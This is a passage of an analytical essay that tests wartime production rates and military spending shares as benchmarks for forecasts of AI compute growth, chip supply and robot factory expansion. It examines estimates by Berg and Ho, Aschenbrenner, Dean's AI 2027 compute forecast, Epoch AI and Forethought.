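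An unadjusted wartime figure is a better lower bound on speed than an adjusted one. Superintelligent managers should do at least as well as Ford's managers did, given the same money and government support and a product of similar difficulty. On this view, 37 months is a defensible lower bound, and seven months is a central estimate for someone persuaded by the argument about management. Even the 37-month bound could fail if robots prove much harder to build than bombers or if governments provide less support.

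Kokotajlo's mistake about tenfold yearly growth also affects the thread's most dramatic forecast. He guessed that superintelligence could reach a billion robots a year in about one year, a fifth of the time he allowed for people. With the slower wartime growth he actually remembered, people would need about 14 years and, at the same ratio, superintelligence would need nearly three.

### Evidence that could narrow the range

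Nobody in this debate derived the factor from data, but some of the necessary data exist. The Senate committee led by Harry Truman investigated Willow Run's production problems in 1943, while they were happening. A historian could use such records to estimate how many of the 37 months were lost to waiting for machines, design changes, recruitment trouble and mistakes. If mistakes and slow decisions accounted for 12 months, removing them would give a factor of only one and a half. A factor of five would require removing about 30 months.

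It would also help to compare wartime plants, since several made the same aircraft under different managers. The differences in how long they took to reach full output would show how much human management mattered. If the best-run plants took 20 months and the average one took 31, for example, a fivefold speed-up would be far outside the human range and would depend on abilities that no human manager has shown.

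For robots, the delivery time of production machinery would limit how much AI management could speed up the conversion. If the slowest essential machine takes six months to arrive, better management can't make the conversion more than about six times faster than Willow Run, unless the AI finds a way to do without that machine. Forecasters could ask toolmakers for these delivery times now.

Companies could also test the claim directly with current AI. They could refit similar production lines, choose at random which ones get AI systems to coach workers and follow up with suppliers, and measure the time from the first order to the planned rate of output. They would need to measure that whole period because the wait for parts might cancel any gain from workers finishing individual tasks faster. One trial would reveal little about superintelligence, but repeating it with each new generation of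 AI would show whether the time saved keeps growing or levels off because companies still have to wait for machines.

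## Using wartime spending as a share of the economy

Some forecasts start from spending rather than factory timetables. Berg and Ho took the share of GDP that the US government spent on its largest technical projects, applied it to today's economy and calculated how much compute the money would buy. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. NASA received about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo Moon programme, equivalent to about $244 billion.

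In July 2025, Berg and Ho concluded that a national AI project on this scale could carry out a training run of about 2e29 arithmetic operations (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) by the end of 2027. Such a run would be about 500 times larger than any at the time and 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. They did not predict that the government would start such a project, but assumed that if it did, money and political support would be ample.

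### From a budget to a training run

The main calculation assumes three years of spending at the NASA level, followed by 100 days of training. Each row of the table multiplies the running total by one more term.

| Term | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $244 billion | $244 billion |
| Three years of purchases, with 30% more computing per dollar each year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 | $974 billion at first-year prices |
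| Share spent on hardware | 0.8 | $779 billion |
| Operations per second per dollar, for an H100 | 2.2e10 | 1.7e22 per second |
| Seconds in 100 days | 8.64 million | 1.5e29 |
| Share of the chips' top speed that training achieves | 0.4 | 5.9e28 |
| Gain from 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones | 2 | 1.2e29 |

Only the share in the first row comes from historical data. If it is wrong by a factor of two, the compute estimate is wrong by the same factor. This method is less sensitive to error than using a wartime growth rate, where a small error compounds every year.

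According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), Apollo itself also peaked at 0.4% of GDP, because about a third of NASA's money went to other work. Berg and Ho say their 0.8% is for NASA as a whole, so calling it "the Apollo share" doubles the programme's cost. At 0.4%, the formula gives about 6e28 operations.

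The formula also assumes that spending stays at its peak share of GDP for three years. The Manhattan Project's spending did not, since the project cost $2.2 billion in total and three years at 0.4% of GDP would have cost about $2.7 billion in the mid-1940s. NASA's budget stayed high for longer, so it is the better model for a sustained programme.

The estimate also depends on when purchases begin. Three years of purchases starting in July 2025 would run until mid-2028, past the original deadline at the end of 2027. A project that started buying in January 2027 would have one year before that deadline, and the formula would give it about 5e28 operations, unless it also took over chips that companies already own.

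### The check against Nvidia's sales

Berg and Ho checked the answer by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion and projected further purchases of about $230 billion a year. Together these would equal 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They estimated that a 100-day run on all of them would perform about 3e29 operations. However, the formula's assumptions about speed and utilisation give 1.8e29, which is closer to their headline figure.

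The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it looks because both depend on similar sums of money. Companies were expected to spend the second sum anyway, so a national project would mainly add control of everyone's chips. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year, out of a total acceleration of about two years.

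Berg and Ho also asked whether the country could power so many chips in one place. They estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, compared with the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, so Berg and Ho thought a government willing to prioritize the project could find enough power.

That estimate is probably too low because it includes the same 0.4 for utilisation, which treats chips that reach 40% of their top speed as drawing 40% of their full power. Chips in training usually draw much more. Without the adjustment, the cluster would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity.

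Berg and Ho list other reasons for caution. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project but also cut off its chips. Developers need time for smaller trial runs before attempting a very large one. A huge order would also push up prices, which the formula does not account for.

### What companies spend now

Private companies have since passed both historical shares without a national project. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It came to $381 billion in 2025, or 1.2% of US GDP, and the forecast for 2026 was $755 billion, or 2.4%.

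The latest figures are higher. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the first four companies' planned 2026 spending at $720 to $740 billion after their third-quarter results. Adding Wachter and Wachter's $65 billion for Oracle gives about $795 billion, or 2.5% of GDP. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reached as much as $828 billion by counting SpaceX instead of Oracle, but that total may include spending on SpaceX's rockets and satellites.

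Not all of this money buys AI hardware. Wachter and Wachter treat the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022 as a pre-boom baseline, which includes warehouses, offices and older cloud services. Some of the rest pays for buildings. Alphabet reported that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026, and data centres the other 35%. The table applies that split to all five companies.

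| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All capital spending | $381 billion (1.2% of GDP) | about $795 billion (2.5%) |
| Increase over 2022 | $226 billion (0.7%) | about $640 billion (2.0%) |
| Servers and networking, at 65% of the increase | $147 billion (0.5%) | about $415 billion (1.3%) |

In Berg and Ho's formula, 80% of the budget goes to hardware, so hardware spending would be $98 billion a year for a Manhattan-sized project and $195 billion a year for a NASA-sized one. By this estimate, the companies passed the Manhattan level in 2025 and the NASA level in 2026.

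The 2026 estimate has a fair amount of room for error. Spending unrelated to AI has probably grown since 2022. In the third quarter, $28 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in spending was outside its cloud division. If the baseline has doubled, the estimate of AI hardware spending falls to about $315 billion. The companies also build abroad, while the GDP figure is American. If they spend only half of that $315 billion in the United States, the share of GDP drops below the NASA benchmark but stays well above the Manhattan one.

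The assumed growth rate of GDP hardly affects the estimate of total spending as a share of GDP. Wachter and Wachter assume that GDP grows 3% a year in current dollars, while BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reported growth at an annual rate of 6.2%. If GDP grew 6% over the whole of 2026, total spending would still be about 2.5% of GDP.

### Why the old shares were never a ceiling

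Companies already plan to spend more than 0.8% of GDP, or about $250 billion a year, on AI, so that share is not the most a country would spend. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion, about 0.7% of GDP. Meta, the smallest spender of Fitzgerald's four companies, plans to spend slightly more than the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

The 0.4% figure is what the bomb cost, and it is weak evidence of how much the government would have paid for a bomb that cost three times more. Planners first expected to spend about $148 million between 1942 and 1944, but the final cost was about 15 times as much. By early 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders had given the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the bomb.

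Private spending has a different limit because companies eventually need customers to pay for what they build. The US government was the only customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. Four of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez covered spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter of 2026, and investors' worries about AI spending contributed to a one-day fall of more than $1 trillion in the value of Nasdaq 100 companies. If lenders and shareholders become unwilling to fund AI spending, it could fall while still far below any wartime share.

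The growth in spending suggests that Berg and Ho's own forecast should be higher. If one project controlled all the AI hardware that the five companies buy from 2025 to 2027, the same formula would give about 2.6e29 operations, more than twice the result from the NASA budget. That hardware includes purchases out of the $1,090 billion of capital spending that Wachter and Wachter estimate for 2027.

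### Aschenbrenner's longer list of precedents

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had used the same two programmes a year earlier. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he extended the trend in AI investment to about $1 trillion a year by 2027, roughly 3% of US GDP. He then checked whether anyone had ever spent on that scale. He used history only to argue that his figure was believable, whereas Berg and Ho derive an amount of compute from a historical share.

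The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program were too small for his argument, so he added railways, telecoms, China's investment boom and wartime borrowing. Some of his figures for these are totals over several years. British railway investment totalled about 40% of GDP over a decade, or about 4% a year. American borrowing in the Second World War, at over 60% of GDP, was also spread over several years. The table gives yearly shares, with other cases for comparison.

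| Spending | Share of GDP in one year |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak | 0.4% |
| NASA, peak | 0.8% |
| US telecoms investment, late-1990s peak | 1.5% |
| Five technology companies, 2026 | 2.5% |
| British railways, 1841–50 average | 4% |
| US defence, Vietnam War peak (1968) | 9.5% |
| US defence, Korean War peak (1952) | 13.2% |
| US defence, Second World War peak | 37.5% to over 40% |

Aschenbrenner's method has done well so far. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, and the five companies alone will probably exceed their 2022 spending by more than that. His forecast of $1 trillion for 2027 also looks likely, since Fitzgerald expects Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to spend that much between them.

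Aschenbrenner's later figures need much larger precedents. He projected spending of about $8 trillion a year on AI around 2030, which is a quarter of today's US GDP, although the spending would be worldwide. China has invested more than 40% of its GDP each year for two decades, but that covers housing, roads and every industry. Major wars are the only good precedents for spending a quarter of an economy on one purpose.

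### Spending a tenth of the economy

Daggett (2010), in *Costs of Major U.S. Wars*, put American defence spending at 37.5% of GDP in 1945. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) gives more than 40% for 1943 and 1944. Part of that money paid the armed forces, which grew to 12 million people, so the share spent on equipment was smaller. The build-up took time. Defence spending was 1.4% of GDP in 1940, according to a column on VoxEU.

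Spending 10% of GDP on compute would be a far smaller effort than the war, and close to what the United States spent on defence during Vietnam. It would come to about $3 trillion a year, more than half of all current private fixed investment in the country. Berg and Ho's formula scales in proportion:

1.2e29 × (10% ÷ 0.8%) = 1.5e30 operations

This answer is too high because the formula assumes that the project can buy any number of chips at the present price. A tenth of GDP would put about $2.4 trillion a year into hardware, roughly six times what the five companies now spend. If chipmakers could only double their deliveries in the first year and the project still spent its whole budget, the average price would triple:

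price multiple = spending multiple ÷ delivery multiple = 6 ÷ 2 = 3

The project would get a third as many chips as the formula gives for that year. The next table extends the calculation over three years. It starts from the five companies' current purchases and assumes that the project gets every chip and that the 30% yearly improvement continues. The growth rates are only illustrative.

| Growth in chip deliveries | Training run after three years |
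|---|---|
| No limit | 1.5e30 |
| Doubling every year | 1.1e30 |
| 1.5-fold every year | 6e29 |
| None | 2.5e29 |

If chip deliveries don't grow, 12.5 times the NASA budget buys only about twice the compute. The rest of the money goes to whoever already has chips to sell, through higher prices. A smaller price jump happened around the start of 2022, when demand exceeded supply and graphics chips sold for two to three times their retail price, according to CSET's *AI and Compute*.

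Several stages of production would limit chip deliveries. Aschenbrenner expected the tightest near-term limits to be high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, because little capacity for either could be diverted from other products. He estimated that a new factory for advanced chips would cost about $20 billion and thought his projections for 2030 would require dozens. With enough money, construction could start on all of them at once, but none would produce chips until it was built and equipped.

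Electricity is another constraint. By Berg and Ho's formula, spending a tenth of GDP for three years would buy about 215 million H100-equivalents. If each drew one kilowatt, as Aschenbrenner assumes, they would use over 40% of current US electricity production, though more efficient chips would reduce that. Aschenbrenner thought gas plants could supply even very large clusters within about two years. But by 2026, waiting times for the largest gas turbines had reached six years, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts.

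Even at today's level of spending, goods lag behind the money available to buy them. In October 2026, Fitzgerald reported, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. Similarly, in the summer of 1940, money for the wartime aircraft programme was available well before contracts were signed.

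A government can have its own project's orders filled first. The Manhattan Project had a priority rating for this, and Berg and Ho expect an AI project to use the Defense Production Act for the same purpose. But priority only moves chips and turbines from one buyer to another. Reallocating them could probably supply a project of NASA's size, which would need about half the hardware that the five companies now buy. A project that spent a tenth of GDP would need several times more than all other buyers' orders, so taking over those orders would not be enough.

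## Applying factory growth rates to AI compute

A compute forecast also needs a growth rate for chip production, because the supply of chips limits how much compute money can buy. One possible source is the wartime record of American factories, which doubled their yearly output of military aircraft, on average, from 1940 to 1944. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown faster, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This doesn't by itself show that chipmakers are expanding production faster than wartime aircraft makers did, because total computing power also grows when each chip becomes more powerful.

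But the aircraft figure counts planes, while compute grows for two reasons. Factories make more chips, and each new chip does more:

growth in compute made = growth in chips made × growth in performance per chip

Wartime production records are mainly evidence about how fast the number of chips could grow. The usual statistics count planes or weigh them, so they leave out how much better a plane of a given weight became during the war. Chip designers have been getting about a third more compute each year from the same area of silicon, and that gain needs no extra factories.

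### AI 2027's compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Dean got this rate by multiplying two annual growth rates. Chip efficiency, or performance per unit of silicon area, would rise 1.35-fold, as it had in the past, and chip production, measured by silicon area, would rise 1.65-fold.

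The 1.65 figure depends on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which Dean expected to be scarcer than silicon. Dean assumed that suppliers would double their raw capacity for both every year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make.

This calculation uses no wartime figure, and Dean assumes very little help from advanced AI. In the scenario, AI systems automate much of AI research during 2027, but this raises the efficiency of that year's average chip only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. The same scenario assumes that superintelligences convert factories to robot production about five times faster than wartime managers converted theirs. The two assumptions differ partly because the compute forecast stops at the end of 2027 and the factory conversions start in 2028.

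Chipmakers have since sold more compute than Dean expected. All figures in the table are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 2024 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Made in 2025 | 11 | 14 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 | 20 sold, 16 running |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 | 52 sold, if recent growth continues |

The later production figures are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, with the last quarter of 2025 taken from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The stock for 2025 is also an Epoch AI estimate, which assumes buyers need about three months to get new chips running. For 2026, the table applies the 2.6-fold yearly growth in total capacity that Epoch AI's *AI chips* page listed in November.

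The close match at the end of 2025 is partly luck, because Dean started from a larger stock (8.5 million at the end of 2024, compared with about 7 million in Epoch's sales data) and then forecast less production. Some of the difference in starting stock may be chips that Epoch left out, since its data begin in 2022 and cover only the largest designers.

If sales reach 52 million by the end of 2026, chipmakers would have to sell another 48 million in 2027 to reach Dean's 100 million. That is 1.5 times what they would have sold in 2026, so the forecast could still come true even if growth slowed sharply.

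Dean also projected that the leading AI company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. That figure includes growth of about 1.5-fold a year in the share of the world's chips that the company uses. It isn't comparable with any production rate, wartime or otherwise, because a company can increase its share without more chips being made.

### Splitting current growth into chips and performance

The 2.5-fold figure comes from Juniewicz and You at Epoch AI, who estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. This quarterly total had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022 includes that surge, so the choice of start year matters for chips as it does for aircraft. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of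 this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The 2023 surge was itself a demand shock, so today's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year already reflects one. Multiplying that rate by Denain and Rivière's range of 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year but, as with drones, adds a second shock to the first.

Growth in AI compute can be roughly split into growth in physical output and growth in performance using Epoch AI's quarterly data. Compute sold in the third quarter of 2025 was 2.9 times that of a year earlier. The share of this increase that came from physical output depends on the unit used to measure that output.

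| Measure of physical output | Growth in physical output | Growth in compute per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip packages, all designers | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Chips' rated power, all designers | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Silicon area, Nvidia only | 1.8 | 1.6 |

A package is the finished unit that goes into a server, and it can contain more than one piece of silicon. Nvidia sold about 3% fewer packages in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but they contained 2.9 times as much compute. The newer packages were much bigger. Dean's figures imply that Nvidia's B200 has about twice as much silicon as an H100. The silicon row is based on the assumptions that a B300 has as much silicon as a B200, and that an H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, has as much as an H100.

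Counting chip packages is therefore misleading in the same way as counting planes. Silicon area and rated power are more like the planes' total weight, and they better measure how much the factories and power supplies had to expand.

The split is approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* documentation gives uncertainty ranges that mostly span a factor of about two, and the H100-equivalent is based on each chip's rated peak speed. The power figures omit an older Amazon chip sold in 2024, so power probably grew slightly less than twofold.

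Data on chip components suggest similar physical growth. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, also does most of the packaging for AI processors. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, TSMC's monthly packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. (A wafer is a disc of silicon on which many chips are made at once.) Capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. American aircraft output grew at very similar rates during the war, 2.5-fold in 1942 and 1.8-fold in 1943.

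TSMC did this without a war or a government able to order other firms to help. But its packaging lines started small, as the aircraft industry had, and their growth rate was already falling.

The largest individual AI systems show a similar pattern. Epoch's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) examined more than 500 of them. Superintelligence's newsletter article on the study, *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, reported that the leading systems' performance grew 2.5-fold a year while their number of chips grew 1.6-fold. Performance per chip therefore grew slightly less than 1.6-fold a year.

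A single quarter can give a very different split between growth in chip numbers and growth in performance per chip. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose about 65% by number and doubled in compute between the second and third quarters of 2026. Compute per chip therefore rose by about a fifth, as Broadcom was switching to a more powerful model. Extending that rate for a year would imply a doubling in performance per chip, much faster than the longer trend.

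### What a wartime ceiling would allow

An analyst might treat wartime growth as the fastest that chipmakers could achieve. The table shows the results of applying each wartime rate directly to compute, which is a mistake, and of applying it only to silicon area while efficiency keeps improving 1.35-fold a year.

| Wartime record | Limit if applied to compute | Limit if applied to silicon |
|---|---|---|
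| US military aircraft by number, 1941–44 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| US military aircraft by number, 1940–44 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| US airframe weight, 1940–44 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| US fighters, in Denain and Rivière's figures | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| US tanks, in Denain and Rivière's figures | 4.47 | 6.0 |

Both rates based on the number of aircraft are below the 2.5-fold growth that chipmakers have already sustained, so neither can be an upper limit when applied directly to compute. The rate for airframe weight is almost the same as current compute growth, and the rates for fighters and tanks are higher.

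After the correction for performance, only the 1941–44 aircraft rate would hold compute growth below its present rate, and the difference would be small. Dean's 2.25-fold growth is below every limit in the right-hand column, so adding a wartime ceiling to the *AI 2027* compute forecast would not change it.

A ceiling would matter to someone who expected compute to grow much faster. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency improved at the usual rate, silicon output would have to grow 3.7-fold a year. In the table, only American tank production grew that fast, and only as an average over three years.

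The efficiency factor is as uncertain as the wartime factor. If advanced AI doubled chip efficiency every year, even the lowest limit would rise to 3.4-fold growth. If efficiency stopped improving, the limits would fall to the wartime rates, and the lower ones would constrain future growth.

### From yearly output to the stock of compute

The limits above apply to yearly output, while forecasts such as Dean's concern the stock. If no chips wear out, the two are related as follows:

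growth multiple of the stock = 1 + growth multiple of output × (last year's output ÷ current stock)

Suppose that chipmakers produced 60 units of a 100-unit stock of compute in the past year, and that their output then starts to grow 4.47-fold a year, as American tank production did.

| Year | Output | Stock at year's end | Growth multiple of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 268 | 368 | 3.7 |
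| 2 | 1,199 | 1,567 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 5,359 | 6,926 | 4.4 |

The stock's growth rate takes time to catch up with that of production because the older chips were made when production was growing more slowly. An analyst who multiplied the stock by 4.47 each year from the first year would expect 1,998 units after two years, 27% too many.

The starting numbers are fairly realistic for AI compute. When output has grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time, 60% of the stock is less than a year old. As long as that growth stays steady, output and stock grow at the same rate, so confusing them causes no error. It does cause an error when the growth rate changes, as it does in a wartime surge.

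Chips also take time to start running after they are sold. Allowing for a three-month lag cut Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 from 20 million H100-equivalents to 16 million. Faster growth would widen the gap between chips sold and chips running, because new chips would be a larger share of the total.

### How much chip capacity could switch to AI

Chip plants can switch from making phone chips to making AI chips, which can raise the output of AI chips long before anyone builds a new plant. They can make this switch only once, as with car plants that switch to making robots.

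Dean's forecast relied on this kind of conversion. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and some of those lines reportedly ran at only 70% of capacity. Dean therefore thought it very unlikely that a shortage of silicon would limit AI chip production before 2028.

The 2025 data were consistent with that view. The four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced processor silicon, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) adds that silicon constrained the designers less because they could outbid phone and PC makers for it.

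The main AI chips moved to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include networking chips and the ordinary processors in AI servers, while Epoch's 12% counts only the main AI chips, as a share of output that includes the older 5-nanometre lines. Even so, the increase in AI's share is large. An average across several production lines can be misleading, because spare capacity on an older line doesn't help a designer whose new chip needs the latest one.

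The table shows the most that AI chipmakers could gain by taking over all remaining production capacity. The last column shows how long that gain would last if chip production kept growing at Dean's rate of 1.65-fold a year. The memory figures come from TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), and the packaging figure from Epoch AI.

| Input | AI's share | Largest one-time gain | Growth it would cover |
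|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers, 2026 | just under 60% | 1.7-fold | 12 months |
| 3-nanometre wafers, 2027 | 86% | 1.2-fold | 4 months |
| Advanced packaging, late 2025 | 80–85% | 1.2-fold | 4 to 5 months |
| Memory wafers, end of 2026 | 22% | 4.5-fold | 3 years |
| Memory wafers, end of 2027 | 30% | 3.3-fold | 2.4 years |

The memory rows overstate what AI could gain because they count only high-bandwidth memory as AI's share of DRAM, the standard type of working memory, and AI servers also need large amounts of ordinary DRAM. TrendForce (2026) reported that Nvidia had halved the ordinary memory on some of its next Rubin modules because it expected supply to stay short through 2027. Nvidia was also considering a lower specification for the later Rubin Ultra, partly because the shortage would limit how many wafers suppliers could use for high-bandwidth memory.

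Memory makers don't always have a financial reason to convert production from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate that high-bandwidth memory takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit. TrendForce found that since early 2026, a wafer of ordinary server memory has earned suppliers more than a wafer of high-bandwidth memory. AI companies can offer higher prices to encourage conversion, whereas the wartime government forced carmakers to convert by banning the production of passenger cars.

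Phones are the largest remaining source of 3-nanometre capacity for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the wafers meant for phones in 2026 could yield about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip, that is 3.5 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of what chipmakers would add to the stock of AI compute in 2026 at recent growth rates. At the same ratio, moving all the phone wafers would add about 14 million H100-equivalents, as much compute as the whole industry sold in 2025. But no new phone processors could then be made on that process, and the extra AI chips would still need memory and packaging.

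After that, further growth would have to come from new plants or better chips. TSMC has to build more clean rooms before it can install more machines, and Chiam and colleagues expect the company to fall short of demand for two years. That delay is similar to the 23 months wartime companies needed to bring a new aircraft engine plant into full operation.

The rate of expansion is very different, however. Dean estimated that advanced wafer capacity grows about 15% a year and expected annual growth in AI chip production to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold after 2027. With the same efficiency gains as before, compute output would then grow about 1.7-fold a year. Silicon became scarce earlier than Dean expected, although total compute has so far exceeded the forecast.

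Doubling every year would be an optimistic central estimate for chip plants. Aircraft makers could draw on the rest of American industry, while TSMC is already running its most advanced lines beyond their rated capacity. A wartime-sized effort might build plants much faster than 15% a year, but we can't tell from the aircraft record how much faster, because aircraft factories didn't need clean rooms or the specialised machines used in them.

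A slowdown in output growth would also take time to slow the growth of the total stock of compute. If output growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year, a stock 60% of which was built in the past year would still double in the first year and grow 1.9-fold in the second.

### Hardware limits in two economic models

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median estimate of 3.6 years. According to Davidson's summary, published by Coefficient Giving, the model simulates better software, better hardware and rising spending on AI training. It doesn't track chip factories directly.

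Hardware improves through research, which uses capital, human workers and AI. Once AI can do some of that research, hardware can improve faster, and better hardware makes more AI labour available for further research. Money and the amount of research therefore limit growth. Davidson also includes a delay between designing a chip and selling it. His best guess is one year, and his conservative value is 2.5 years, based on the time needed to build a new chip plant.

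GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, includes a maximum level of hardware efficiency. Epoch AI gives the rule as an equation, which in words is:

growth in efficiency = growth from research × (log maximum − log current) ÷ (log maximum − log starting)

The fraction starts at one and falls to zero as hardware approaches the maximum. For example, if the best possible hardware were 1,000 times as efficient as today's, the fraction would be two-thirds after a tenfold improvement and one-third after a hundredfold one. At that point, the same research effort would raise efficiency only a third as fast as at the start.

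Neither model uses a wartime production rate as its hardware limit, and the values that Davidson and Epoch chose for these limits do not seem to be based on wartime figures. The limits concern how much research can improve chips, how much people spend and how long a new design takes to reach the market. Aircraft and tank output has little bearing on how much research can improve chips, and the chip industry has its own data on how long new designs take to reach the market.

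A wartime rate could still be useful in such a model if spending suddenly rose much faster than factories could expand. Suppose AI developers' funding rose tenfold in a year. An analyst might assume that chip production would only double, as wartime aircraft output did. With the usual efficiency gains, compute output would then rise 2.7-fold instead of more than tenfold. But TSMC's packaging lines would be a closer precedent for packaging, since they grew 2.6-fold and then 1.9-fold during a surge in demand for AI chips. For the silicon, the analyst would need to know how quickly TSMC could build and equip clean rooms with unlimited money.

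## Checking the result against estimates from costs and inputs

Forecasters can also estimate how fast robots could multiply by comparing what factories and robots produce with what they cost, which requires no production history. These estimates tend to give a doubling time of about a year, the same as for American military aircraft output from 1940 to 1944. How strongly they support the wartime figures depends on their assumptions and on how much they rely on each other.

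### Forethought's factory and robot calculations

In May 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought published a note with two rough calculations, one based on factories and one on robots. American manufacturers own buildings and equipment worth about $5.4 trillion and produce about $2.6 trillion of value a year, so they need roughly two years to produce as much as they own. The note gives both amounts in billions, but they must be trillions, since *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. The error doesn't change the two-year estimate because it affects both amounts equally.

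Forethought then shortens the two years to one year or less. The table shows roughly what that would take, assuming that a tenth of the capital wears out each year and that running factories around the clock raises output by 40%.

| Step | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| Capital divided by yearly output | 2.1 |
| New factories start producing at once and help build more | 1.4 |
| A tenth of the capital wears out each year | 1.8 |
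| Factories run around the clock | 1.2 |

One year is therefore slightly optimistic but achievable. A bigger weakness is that the calculation treats manufacturing as self-sufficient. Much of the $2.6 trillion is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build factories, and manufacturers depend on other industries for buildings and electricity.

In the robot calculation, a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this estimate because robots also need factories, which cost money and take time to build.

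These adjustments can be tested with a formula from the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*:

growth rate = (yearly output ÷ capital) × e^(−growth rate × delay)

The delay is the time between paying for new capital and using it. The next table gives doubling times in months if each robot still does $240,000 of work a year.

| Other capital needed per robot | No delay | Six months | One year |
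|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| $140,000 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| $400,000 | 17 | 21 | 24 |

A doubling time of one year is consistent with a six-month delay and $140,000 of factories and tools per robot. If each robot needs $400,000 of factories and tools, the doubling time is close to two years. The cost of the factories and tools therefore matters more than the price of the robot itself.

The $240,000 figure is also uncertain because it is based on paying something like human wages for the robot's work. Those wages reflect a shortage of workers, which mass-produced robots would end. If the value of the work halved before the robots became cheaper to make, the payback time would double.

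Forethought is not entirely consistent about the initial doubling time. The main text puts it "on the order of a year", while the appendix concludes that it is probably a few years. The appendix gives some reasons to favour the faster end of its range, such as that people would help the robots and existing factories could switch to making them. It also notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. Those products show that fast growth is possible with human workers, but they are better evidence for a doubling time of two years than of one.

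Forethought estimates that human workers directed by AI could raise physical output about tenfold. It gets this figure by multiplying three gains and rounding the result. More productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and moving people from office jobs to manual ones would double it again. Multiplying the first two gains may count some of the same improvement twice, because getting more out of staff is part of running a firm well.

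The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is much more cautious about management. It reports that a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more than an average one from the same inputs, and it assumes AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad factories. Some of the difference arises because Forethought looks closer to the very top of the range. David Manheim, quoted in a comment on Forethought's note, argued that the gain could be larger than Forethought thinks because the best workers may be many times better than average.

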